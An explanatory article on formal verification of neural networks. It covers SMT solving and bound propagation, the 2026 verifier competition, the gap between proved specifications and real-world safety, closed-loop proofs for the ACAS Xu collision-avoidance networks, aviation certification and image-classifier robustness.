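# What formal verification of neural networks proves about safety, and what an incomplete specification leaves out

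## What a solver proves about a neural network and what testing shows

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or an electronic circuit meets a written requirement. In an early example from 1949, Alan Turing proved, one instruction at a time, that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. Proofs about programs still follow that pattern, as Albarghouthi notes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). Over the past decade, researchers have extended the method to neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written instructions.

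A proof can establish how a network behaves on infinitely many inputs at once, while each test checks only one. Engineers want that coverage for networks that advise pilots or set drug doses. But the computer proves a mathematical statement, and the safety of the flight or the patient depends on how well that statement matches the world.

### Networks and specifications

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds constants, and passes each result through an activation function. Verification work usually uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero when its input z is negative (the unit is "off") and z itself otherwise ("on"). In a ReLU network, every activation function is a ReLU, though some layers, usually the last, may have none.

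Even a tiny network's function can be hard to work out from its weights. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, compares two networks, each with two inputs, three ReLUs and one output. One has weights of 1, 0 and −1 and computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and Bollig remarks that its function is less clear. It outputs 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so it seems to approximate the maximum. But for (−10, −20) it outputs 10.06 when the larger input is −10, an error that the three tests on positive inputs did not reveal.

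To prove anything about a network, someone first has to write a specification, the formal statement to prove. It consists of a declared input range, which is the set of inputs the proof covers (often an interval for each variable), and a property, which is the condition the output must meet for every input in that range. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write this in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* as "for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))", where f is the network, P describes the range and Q is the property.

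Engineers usually cannot specify full correctness, so they specify narrower properties. Nobody can write a formula for the set of pictures that contain a cat, and Albarghouthi points out that this is why people train networks for such tasks. The most studied property is local robustness, which requires a classifier to give the same label to every input within a fixed distance of a given input. When the inputs are physical quantities, the specification can refer to them directly. For example, collision-avoidance networks for aircraft must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

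### One query from start to finish

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. The engineer gives the solver the network's equations, the declared input range and the opposite of the property to be proved. The solver searches for a counterexample, which is an input inside the range for which the property fails. If it finds one, it returns "satisfiable" and prints the counterexample. A result of "unsatisfiable" proves that no counterexample exists.

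This reversal can be confusing at first, because the negative answer is the good one. It can also lead to mistakes, because whoever writes a specification in VNN-LIB, the query language that most tools share, has to negate the property by hand. Cordeiro and colleagues count this among the language's weaknesses.

Consider a network with one input and two ReLUs:

f(x) = 2·max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 3)

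Suppose the declared input range is 0 ≤ x ≤ 4 and the property is f(x) ≤ 5. The solver has to decide whether any x in that range gives f(x) > 5. The two ReLUs put bends in f, but each can only be on or off, which gives four combinations, and f is a straight line within each combination.

| max(0, x − 1) | max(0, x − 3) | Where this happens | f(x) there | What f(x) > 5 would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
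| off | off | x ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 > 5, impossible |
| on | off | 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 | 2x − 2 | x > 3.5, outside this piece |
| on | on | x ≥ 3 | x + 1 | x > 4, outside the declared range |
| off | on | x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 3 | none | no such x |

Every row ends in a contradiction, so the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds for all x from 0 to 4. If we widen only the range, to 0 ≤ x ≤ 5, the row with both ReLUs on has solutions. The property then fails at x = 4.5, for example, where f(x) = 5.5. The solver therefore proved only that the network's output never exceeds 5 for inputs from 0 to 4.

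A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLUs each, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so no solver can check every combination. Guy Katz and colleagues avoided most of that work in *Reluplex* (2017), an SMT solver for linear arithmetic with ReLUs. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities. Simplex alone cannot represent the bend in a ReLU. Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, repairs the inconsistencies as it runs, and splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only when repair is not enough. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that in many cases most ReLUs never need a split. Reluplex could therefore analyse networks ten times larger than earlier tools could.

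### Why the search is hard

Such savings are limited, because deciding whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" is quick to check given the right evidence. Here the evidence is the counterexample, which can be checked by running the network on it and looking at the output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) uses this argument for networks whose layers are only four neurons wide, and shows that the problem is NP-complete even for them.

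"Complete" means that every other problem in NP translates into this one. The classic starting point is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, max(0, c − a − b) equals 0 when this clause holds and 1 when it fails, so a single ReLU can check the clause. Network inputs are real numbers, so a second constraint has to force each input x to be 0 or 1. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be zero does this, because for x between 0 and 1 the expression is zero only at the two endpoints. A counterexample to the resulting specification is a solution of the original 3-SAT problem. A fast method for all network queries would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

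*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) repaired flaws in the original proofs of this result without changing the conclusion. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single layer. Unless 3-SAT turns out to be easy, these worst-case results rule out a method that is fast on every network, but they don't establish how hard the problem is for any particular network.

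### Soundness, completeness and "unknown"

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it can prove every true property of the kind it handles. Working through the table of phases is both sound and complete, given unlimited time. Many tools give up completeness to gain speed, so they need a third verdict, "unknown", for when they find neither a proof nor a counterexample. A complete tool also leaves the property undecided if it runs out of time.

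The main source of speed is bound propagation, which starts with limits on the input and computes limits for each layer in turn until it reaches the output. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes a family of such methods, and their differences are visible even in the small network above.

The method that needs the least computation uses plain intervals. If x lies between 0 and 4, then max(0, x − 1) lies between 0 and 3, and twice that lies between 0 and 6. The other term, max(0, x − 3), lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first puts f(x) between −1 and 6. These bounds are correct but too loose, because f could reach 6 only if x were 4 in the first term and at most 3 in the second. Since 6 is more than 5, the verdict is "unknown".

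Linear bounds do better because they are functions of x. On this range, max(0, x − 1) is at most 3x/4, and max(0, x − 3) is at least λ(x − 3) for any slope λ from 0 to 1. So f(x) ≤ 3x/2 − λ(x − 3). When λ = 0, the right-hand side reaches 6, which is no improvement. When λ = 1, it becomes x/2 + 3, which is at most 5 on this range, and this proves the property without splitting. A method called α-CROWN chooses the slopes automatically, adjusting one for each ReLU that could be either on or off.

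Sometimes no choice of slope gives a bound tight enough to prove a true property. For example, f(x) ≥ 0 holds on the same range, but the best lower bound this method can reach is −0.25, so the verdict is again "unknown". Branch and bound then splits the problem at x = 3, where the second ReLU switches on. Below 3, f is twice a ReLU, so it cannot be negative. Above 3, f(x) = x + 1, which is positive, so the property holds on the whole range. In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting until it proves the property on every piece, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. α,β-CROWN computes bounds for thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor, which is a large part of why verifiers can now handle much bigger networks than Reluplex did.

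### What tools could handle in 2026

Developers of verifiers compare their tools every year in a competition with shared networks, specifications and hardware. The 2026 round had thirteen tools, and its networks ranged from about a hundred parameters (weights and added constants) to 138 million, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, either with a proof or with a counterexample. Its results on four sets of queries show how uneven that reach is:

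| Networks | Parameters | Queries | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

Size is a poor guide to difficulty. The winning tool solved all 18 queries on the largest network, some of which altered just one pixel, but failed on more than a third of the queries on transformers with a two-thousandth as many parameters. Difficulty depends more on how many units could be either on or off within the declared range, and on how hard the activation functions are to analyze. For one set of queries in the competition, the designers rewrote a network so that it computed the same function but more of its ReLUs could switch, which made the same property harder to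 prove. Progress on the easier problems has been fast. Some of the collision-avoidance queries took days or never finished when researchers first posed them, but in 2026 three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

The percentages also depend on which queries are selected. On a new set of 60 queries about image classifiers trained to be easy to prove, the winner settled only 63%. The designer had picked over half of those queries because the same tool had earlier needed more than 100 seconds to settle them or had failed to do so within 1,000. About 5% of the 60,000 queries he drew from timed out.

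A tool whose method is sound in theory can still have bugs. Although the judges deducted 150 points for a wrong result and gave 10 for a right one, eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result marked incorrect (a category that includes invalid counterexamples). The winner had one, and the lowest-placed tool had 955, mostly because of a late programming error. Vibecheck, which came second, had none. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

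A wrong "proved" verdict is much harder to catch than a wrong counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. On the vision transformers, one tool reported proving all 200 properties, while the winner reported proving 123. That may be a real advance, but the designers of those queries had already removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound tools. The organisers' long-term aim is for every "proved" verdict to come with a proof that a separate program can check.

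Verifiers cannot yet handle a whole large language model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied them to parts of language models, one layer at a time, and report that the tools "do not scale yet to the full model". Checking every possible prompt is also infeasible. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) observes that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all.

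### From a proof to a safety claim

Suppose the small network controls a pump that refills a water tank four metres deep. The input x is a gauge reading of how far the water is below the full mark, in metres, and f(x) is the flow in litres per minute. The pipe bursts above 5 litres per minute. The solver has proved that f(x) ≤ 5 for x from 0 to 4, but we need four more assumptions to conclude that the installation is safe.

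The proof applies only while real inputs stay in the declared range. The tank is four metres deep, but a faulty gauge can still read 4.5, and the pump will then push 5.5 litres per minute into the pipe. For images and text, even declaring the range is difficult, because nobody can say precisely which inputs a network will receive in use. Cordeiro and colleagues write that the common workaround is to draw a small region around each training example and prove the property there. In one of the competition's text benchmarks, each region is a box around the numerical codes of a sentence and its machine-generated rewordings, so a user's own rewording may fall outside every box.

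The property has to rule out the harm. A network that outputs zero for every input also satisfies f(x) ≤ 5, but with that network the tank runs dry. The specification gap is the difference between what the specification requires and what safety requires in the real setting. More computing can't close this gap, because the solver checks only what the specification states.

Proving that the tank never empties takes more than the network's equations, because the pump changes the water level and the level determines the next reading. A system whose outputs change the surroundings that supply its next inputs is called a closed loop, and a proof about it needs an environment model, a mathematical description of those surroundings. The solver takes this model as given, so the model has to be right. Suppose that in the model users draw at most 4 litres per minute. When the water is 3 metres down,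 the pump delivers f(3) = 4, which at least matches the outflow, so the level can never sink further and the tank never empties. This proof is valid, but if users in fact draw 6 litres per minute, the tank still empties because the pump delivers at most 5.

Finally, the running program has to compute the same function that the solver analysed. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but chips round. In the example, f(4) is exactly 5, so a single upward rounding would break the limit. The tools also work on a copy of the network translated into a standard file format, and Cordeiro and colleagues complain that the format's documentation doesn't properly define some operations mathematically. Verifying the rounded program directly is possible in principle but can be even harder. For quantized networks, which store numbers with few bits, it is PSPACE-hard, which researchers believe is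 well beyond NP (*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, 2023).

Engineers use "verification" for showing that a system meets its specification and "validation" for showing that it does what its users need in its intended use. Regulators give both words legal definitions. For a village water pump, proving that the flow never exceeds 5 litres per minute is verification, and finding out whether the village has water in August is validation.

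### What a clean test supports

Testing instead tries the system on a sample of cases. If each trial fails independently with unknown probability p, the chance that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n trials without a failure, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, all n trials would succeed less than 5% of the time.

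Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule of three whenever a journal reports a complication rate of zero. Under this rule, which works for n above 30, n trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 3/n. After 100 operations without a death, the death rate could still be 3%. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. The bound applies only to the population that supplied the trials, so a thousand runs without a failure in one hospital or climate set no limit on the failure rate in another.

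If the pump's faulty gauge reads above 4 once in every 10,000 readings, a test of 300 random readings will find no failures about 97% of the time. The tester may then correctly say that the failure rate is probably below 1%, but at one reading a minute, the pump still exceeds the limit about once a week. A solver given a declared range of 0 to 5 immediately finds the counterexample x = 4.5. It can't determine how often such a reading occurs, if ever, because the proof treats all inputs in the range alike, however likely they are.

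Testers can also search for failures instead of sampling at random, typically by following the network's gradients towards a violation. This finds many counterexamples with little compute. But a search that finds none doesn't support the 3/n bound, because its inputs are not a random sample, and it doesn't prove the property, because it has not covered the whole range. One part of the 2026 competition contains counterexamples that its designers hid from such searches. A simple tool that relied on gradient search found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

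There is no substitute for trials in checking the assumptions themselves. A trial of the whole installation exercises the gauge, the chip, the pump and the users' habits together, so it can expose an error in any of them. The tester needs to know the ground truth, or what is actually the case, from a source independent of the system. Somebody has to measure the water with a stick, because the gauge may be wrong.

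A modest test can also make a proof more useful by showing how often it applies. Suppose a test compares the gauge with 3,000 true water levels, drawn independently from the pump's normal operation, and every reading is between 0 and 4. Then, with 95% confidence, no more than about one reading in a thousand falls outside the declared range in that operation, and the proof covers the rest.

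## Aircraft collision avoidance: proofs about the network and about the flight

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses sensor data about a nearby aircraft (the intruder) to advise its own aircraft (the ownship) whether to turn. It belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing to succeed TCAS, which all large commercial aircraft must carry today. Researchers have proved many properties of a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, and its networks have become one of the most popular test cases for verifiers. Other researchers later showed that an aircraft can still collide with an intruder even if it follows these networks' advisories perfectly. The two findings are compatible because the proofs were about single advisories, while the collisions result from long sequences of them.

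### From a lookup table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu modeled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next situations with known probabilities. They then computed the best action for each situation, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. The resulting lookup table, which maps sensor measurements to advisories, takes up more than 2 gigabytes. *Reluplex* mentions concern that certified flight hardware may not have that much memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, using less than 3 megabytes in total.

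The system works from seven quantities:

- the distance between the two aircraft
- the angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The last two quantities select one of 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine time values from 0 to 100 seconds. The selected network takes the other five quantities as inputs and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs.

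These networks were an early prototype, and the main development of ACAS Xu kept using the lookup table. The faults described below are in the prototype.

### Ten properties of single advisories

In 2017 Katz and colleagues used their solver to check ten specifications on these networks. Three of them show how differently such checks can turn out:

| Property | Declared input range | What the network must do | Result in 2017 |
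|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distance at least 55,947.691 feet, ownship speed at least 1,145 feet per second, intruder speed at most 60 | Give "clear of conflict" a score of at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks in about 110 hours; timed out on 4 |
| 3 | Distance 1,500 to 1,800 feet, intruder within 0.06 radians of straight ahead and flying towards the ownship (relative heading at least 3.10 radians), speeds at least 980 and 960 feet per second | Not advise "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested, in about 8 hours |
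| 8 | Distance up to 60,760 feet, intruder behind and to the right, headings within 0.1 radians of each other, both speeds 600 to 1,200 feet per second | Advise "clear of conflict" or weak left | Counterexample in the one network tested, after about 11 hours |

Property 8 applies to the network for a previous advisory of weak left and a large vertical separation. On the counterexample to this property, the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to remove it by retraining. The table was the standard of correctness here, but nobody had proved that following it keeps aircraft apart, and earlier work had found the original ACAS X design unsafe in some situations.

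A specification can also be too strict. Property 2 covers the same distant, slow intruder as property 1 and requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score of the five advisories. The solver found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks tested, but Katz and colleagues judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may get advice to keep turning even when the intruder is far away. In both cases the solver worked correctly, and people still had to decide whether the network or the specification was wrong.

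Solving times have since fallen sharply. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, the verifier PyRAT proved property 1 for all 45 networks in a little over a minute in total, not counting start-up time. The fastest tool took no more than 13 seconds on any of the first 88 collision-avoidance queries in their list of running times. The computers were different too, but better hardware alone doesn't explain a drop from 110 hours to about a minute. Reluplex calculated with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness. Several tools that use other methods now return the same verdict on property 1, which makes the earlier result more credible.

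### What a single advisory leaves open

Property 3 rules out "clear of conflict" when an intruder is dead ahead and approaching, but it doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will stay safely apart. Its declared range includes two aircraft 1,800 feet apart, flying at each other at 980 and 960 feet per second. They close at 1,940 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways in that time. If the two are at the same altitude, they will pass within 200 feet of each other whatever the network advises. In aviation, a near mid-air collision is any encounter closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

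Property 5 applies even later in the encounter. It requires a strong right turn when an intruder at the same altitude is approaching from the left and 250 to 400 feet away, which is already inside the limit.

These proofs are worth having because a network that failed either check would clearly be broken. But neither property covers the advice that keeps aircraft apart, which has to come much earlier.

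Proofs of this kind are called open-loop. They cover one run of the network, from an input in the declared range to its output. Whether the aircraft stay apart is a closed-loop question. When the ownship turns, the distance and angles change, and a second later the system runs again on the new values, perhaps with a different network because the previous advisory has changed. An encounter can last more than two minutes, so its outcome depends on over a hundred advisories in a row, each of which may look sensible by itself. A proof about the whole sequence needs an environment model, which consists of equations for how both aircraft move.

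Katz and colleagues were aware of this. They suggested combining their solver with existing work on the regions where an ACAS X controller cannot cause a collision, to verify that following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the closed-loop claim for the networks' full operating range. They chose assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. The ownship also keeps a constant speed. It receives a new advisory every second and immediately turns at exactly the advised rate. Each encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active. An encounter is unsafe if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with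 no vertical separation left.

The search starts from the collisions and works backwards. Bak and Tran divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading, last advisory, and whether the aircraft were converging vertically. For each group, the equations of motion give the exact set of situations one second earlier. The program runs the networks on those earlier situations, rounded to a grid, and keeps only the ones in which the networks would have issued the advisory that led to the collision. It repeats this step for each earlier second. If no situations remain before the search reaches the edge of the system's range, no encounter can end in that group of collisions. If the search reaches the edge, it has found a complete encounter, from first contact to impact.

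Rounding makes the search feasible because the program only has to run the networks on a finite number of inputs. It doesn't have to analyze their internals, so the method works for any size or type of network. But a trail belongs to a slightly different system, one that rounds its inputs, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks without rounding. If the collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and searched again.

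They usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one encounter, a fast intruder comes into range of a slow ownship. The networks command a turn at once, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might fix that. In a more worrying encounter, the intruder approaches from behind while the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's straight path. The networks then command a turn back into that path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

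Evaluators usually measure collision avoidance systems by simulating many encounters with and without the system and comparing the number of near collisions. A system that prevents many collisions and causes a few will score well, so this measure can hide the collisions it causes.

Bak and Tran also suggest a cause for one of the failures. In a 159-second encounter, the advice flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π. Both values mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Engineers can look for this kind of fault in other systems, and a collision rate would not have revealed it.

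Ordinary testing would probably have found collisions in level encounters but missed those with vertical convergence. An earlier evaluation of the networks had simulated 1.5 million encounters, so Bak and Tran ran batches of that size with random starting states and their own favourable assumptions, a hundred batches for each type of encounter. Level batches contained 17 collisions on average. Batches with vertical convergence averaged 0.07, so about 93% of them would contain none. By the rule of three, we can infer from a batch without collisions that the failure rate is probably below two in a million, but not where the remaining failures are. In the simulated collisions with vertical convergence, the ownship never flew faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found such a collision at 964 feet per second.

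Bak and Tran obtained a proof for part of the operating range. When the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, none of 3.7 million groups of collisions can be traced back to the start of an encounter. Establishing this took about 32 minutes. The proof covers only the version of the system that rounds its inputs, so it applies to an aircraft only if the onboard system rounds them the same way. The method also looks for collisions only once a second, so it can miss some. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second. At ownship speeds just below the proven range, between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the original networks fail.

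If the sensors are perfect and the ownship obeys instantly, only bad advice can cause a collision, so a collision found under these favourable assumptions is strong evidence of a flaw in the advice. A safety proof under the same assumptions is weaker evidence, because it doesn't cover intruders that turn, noisy sensors or late responses, all of which a real system must handle.

### Deriving the network's property from a proof about the flight

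A closed-loop proof can treat the motion and the network separately. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) first prove a property of the motion, then use it to work out what the network has to satisfy. Their method, called VerSAILLE, is easiest to understand through one of their examples, in which one car follows another.

Suppose the gap is 50 metres and the rear car is closing at 20 metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and its controller makes a decision once a second. The car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop closing, so it can still avoid a crash. If the controller lets the car coast for one second, the gap shrinks to 30 metres while the car still needs 40. If the controller brakes fully, the gap after one second is 32.5 metres and the car needs only 22.5. The controller is therefore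 permitted to brake fully in this state but not to coast.

The condition "the gap is larger than the braking distance" is an invariant. If it holds now and the controller takes a permitted action, it will still hold at the next decision. Repeating the argument shows that it holds after any number of such decisions, and as long as it holds, the cars have not touched. Teuber and colleagues write such arguments in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with physical motion, and check them with a theorem prover. The proof does not involve a network, so it applies to any controller that takes only permitted actions.

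The network verifier then takes the states that satisfy the invariant as its input range and runs an open-loop check that the network's action is permitted in each of them. If there is no counterexample, the proof about the motion also applies when the network is in control, for a trip of any length.

An invariant is a better source of specifications than an engineer's judgement alone. Property 3 covers some states in which no advice could help, whereas an invariant covers only states from which a safe action still exists. A violation therefore means that the network's advice broke the rules for permitted actions when a safe action was available. A violation doesn't always lead to a crash, because the rules may exclude some harmless actions.

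The derived queries are harder to solve. The braking distance contains a squared term, and most verifiers accept only linear constraints. For aircraft, the formulas have up to 112 distinct conditions, and multiplying out the worst of them could produce 39 trillion queries. Teuber and colleagues wrote an algorithm, Mosaic, that groups the conditions so that about 19,000 queries are enough. Mosaic replaces curves with straight segments, passes the resulting linear queries to an existing verifier, and uses exact arithmetic to discard counterexamples caused only by the approximation.

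The effort is worthwhile when the guarantee has to hold indefinitely. On the car example, Teuber and colleagues also tried four tools that compute forwards in time which states the car can reach. Only one proved anything, and it showed only that the car would not crash within 0.1 seconds from 0.009% of the states. VerSAILLE took 124 seconds to prove that a retrained network was safe for unlimited time, except at very small distances, where the car would need a backup controller. About 3% of the first network's inputs had led to unsafe actions, so Teuber and colleagues started some of the retraining runs from these counterexamples.

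An existing proof about the vertical manoeuvres of ACAS X was applied to neural networks for a vertical version of the system, which advises climbing or descending instead of turning. These networks have 270 ReLUs and choose among nine advisories. The analysis covered intruders in level flight, 6 to 40 seconds before the aircraft would meet.

The results depend on the previous advisory. When it was "do not climb" or "do not descend", the solver proved the derived property in about 20 minutes. For each of the other six previous advisories that Teuber and colleagues examined, it found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one encounter they traced, the system first advises a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute, then the network reverses the advice to a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute, and a near collision follows six seconds later. The encounter starts in a state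 that satisfies the invariant, so the near collision was avoidable.

Even the two successful proofs rest on conditions that real flights may not meet:

- **The intruder flies level.** When Teuber and colleagues allowed it to climb or descend, they found counterexamples for "do not climb" and "do not descend" as well.
- **The proofs ignore "clear of conflict".** A network that wrongly gave the all-clear in a dangerous state would not violate the property.
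- **The pilot responds firmly enough.** The model requires an acceleration of at least a quarter of g towards the advised rate, or a third of g when the advisory is to strengthen a climb or descent. A more hesitant pilot falls outside the proof.
- **The network gets the true state.** In the theorem, the network reads the same variables that the equations of motion use, so sensor error is covered only if someone adds it to the model.

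Modellers can add such disturbances. Teuber and colleagues included wind in another example, an airship that has to steer around obstacles. Their trained network flew the airship for 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash, but the verifier then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input range. The failures require particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occur when the simulator draws each gust at random. Real gusts may follow quite different patterns, and only wind measurements can show how often the dangerous sequences occur.

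### How aviation counts a proof as evidence

The main certification standard for airborne software is DO-178C, and its supplement DO-333 covers formal methods. Formal analysis can replace some testing, but some has to stay because, as with the water pump, a proof about the program doesn't check the chip or the sensors. In a set of slides, the avionics supplier Collins Aerospace (2019) answers "Some, but not all" to whether formal methods can eliminate testing, and "Maybe" to whether they can satisfy certification objectives, with a reference to DO-333.

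Neural networks do not fit these standards directly. Later slides from Collins Aerospace (2023) likened checking how a network responds near the boundary of its intended operating conditions to the robustness tests in DO-178C, which feed abnormal inputs to a program. A verifier could cover a whole range of abnormal inputs, so a proof would be well suited to a task that certification already recognises.

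The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace studied this possibility in a joint project called ForMuLA, which published its report in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the project looked for ways to use formal methods in the design assurance of systems that contain machine learning, particularly neural networks. Collins Aerospace says the project identified several important certification objectives that formal methods could help to meet, and put them forward as an "anticipated means of compliance". This is encouraging for developers of verifiers, although an anticipated means of compliance is not yet a rule.

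The project's practical example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft component, so that airlines can replace it when it is worn instead of on a fixed schedule. Collins Aerospace has also contributed three networks for this task to the verification competition, and Ladner and colleagues list their specifications. One group requires the estimate to stay stable when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%. Another requires it to move in a consistent direction when inputs shift by 5% to 20%. The third requires it to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges. All of these are open-loop properties, and none compares the estimate with how long the component really lasts. That comparison requires running components until they wear out, or at least following them in service.

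EASA's next research project, on approving machine learning applications, took up this other side of the problem. According to EASA, it examined how representative the training data are, what developers can guarantee about performance on new data, and how robust the models are. Its three use cases were ACAS Xu, speech recognition for air traffic control, and visual inspection of aircraft for maintenance. The findings contributed to the agency's guidance paper on AI, and the final report is meant to support EASA's rulemaking task on AI, RMT.0742.

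A dedicated industry standard has taken longer. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use AI. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September of that year. At the time, the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE lists June 2027 as the target for a document of supporting information and for a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

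## Image classifiers proved stable under small changes

The aircraft specifications refer to distances, angles and speeds, but an image classifier receives only the brightness of each pixel. Nobody knows a formula over pixels that holds for exactly the images that show a tumour, or a handwritten 7. People write a 7 thick or thin, upright or slanted, with or without a crossbar, and each version produces different pixel values. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), an early paper on verifying image classifiers, takes agreement with human labels as the ideal, but people can't label every possible image for a solver to check. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, write that specifying such a task by hand is "no easier than directly programming a solution".

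Researchers therefore start from labelled examples. The property they prove around each one is local robustness. For a network f, a correctly classified image x and a distance ε, it requires:

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ within distance ε of x

The usual distance, L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, ε = 0.03 lets each pixel become lighter or darker by up to 0.03, independently of the others. Another distance, L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Some verifiers instead count the changed pixels, however large each change is. *FocusBranch* (2026), for example, presents a method whose proofs cover every change to up to a set number of pixels.

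Local robustness can stand in for correctness only if no change within ε alters what the image shows. In that case, a label that is correct for x is also correct for every other image in the region.

### What a robustness proof rules out

A 28 × 28 greyscale image has 784 pixels, usually stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. If each pixel's value may rise or fall by up to three, it can take at most seven values, so a proof covers up to 7⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10⁶⁶².

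This coverage is most valuable against attackers, who search the region for adversarial examples, which are images altered so that the network misclassifies them. The changes are often too faint for a person to notice. A tester's search can miss some of these images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, note that networks look about 1% more accurate under a standard gradient attack than under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks. A still stronger attack might lower the measured accuracy further, but no future attack can succeed inside a region where the network has been proved stable.

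Engineers can also use proofs to compare a network's weaknesses. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, checked one network against noise, brightness changes, contrast changes and some combinations. A proof for one size of change covers every smaller size, and a counterexample at one size refutes robustness at every larger size. They used this to skip nearly 60% of the solver queries. They found the network considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast changes.

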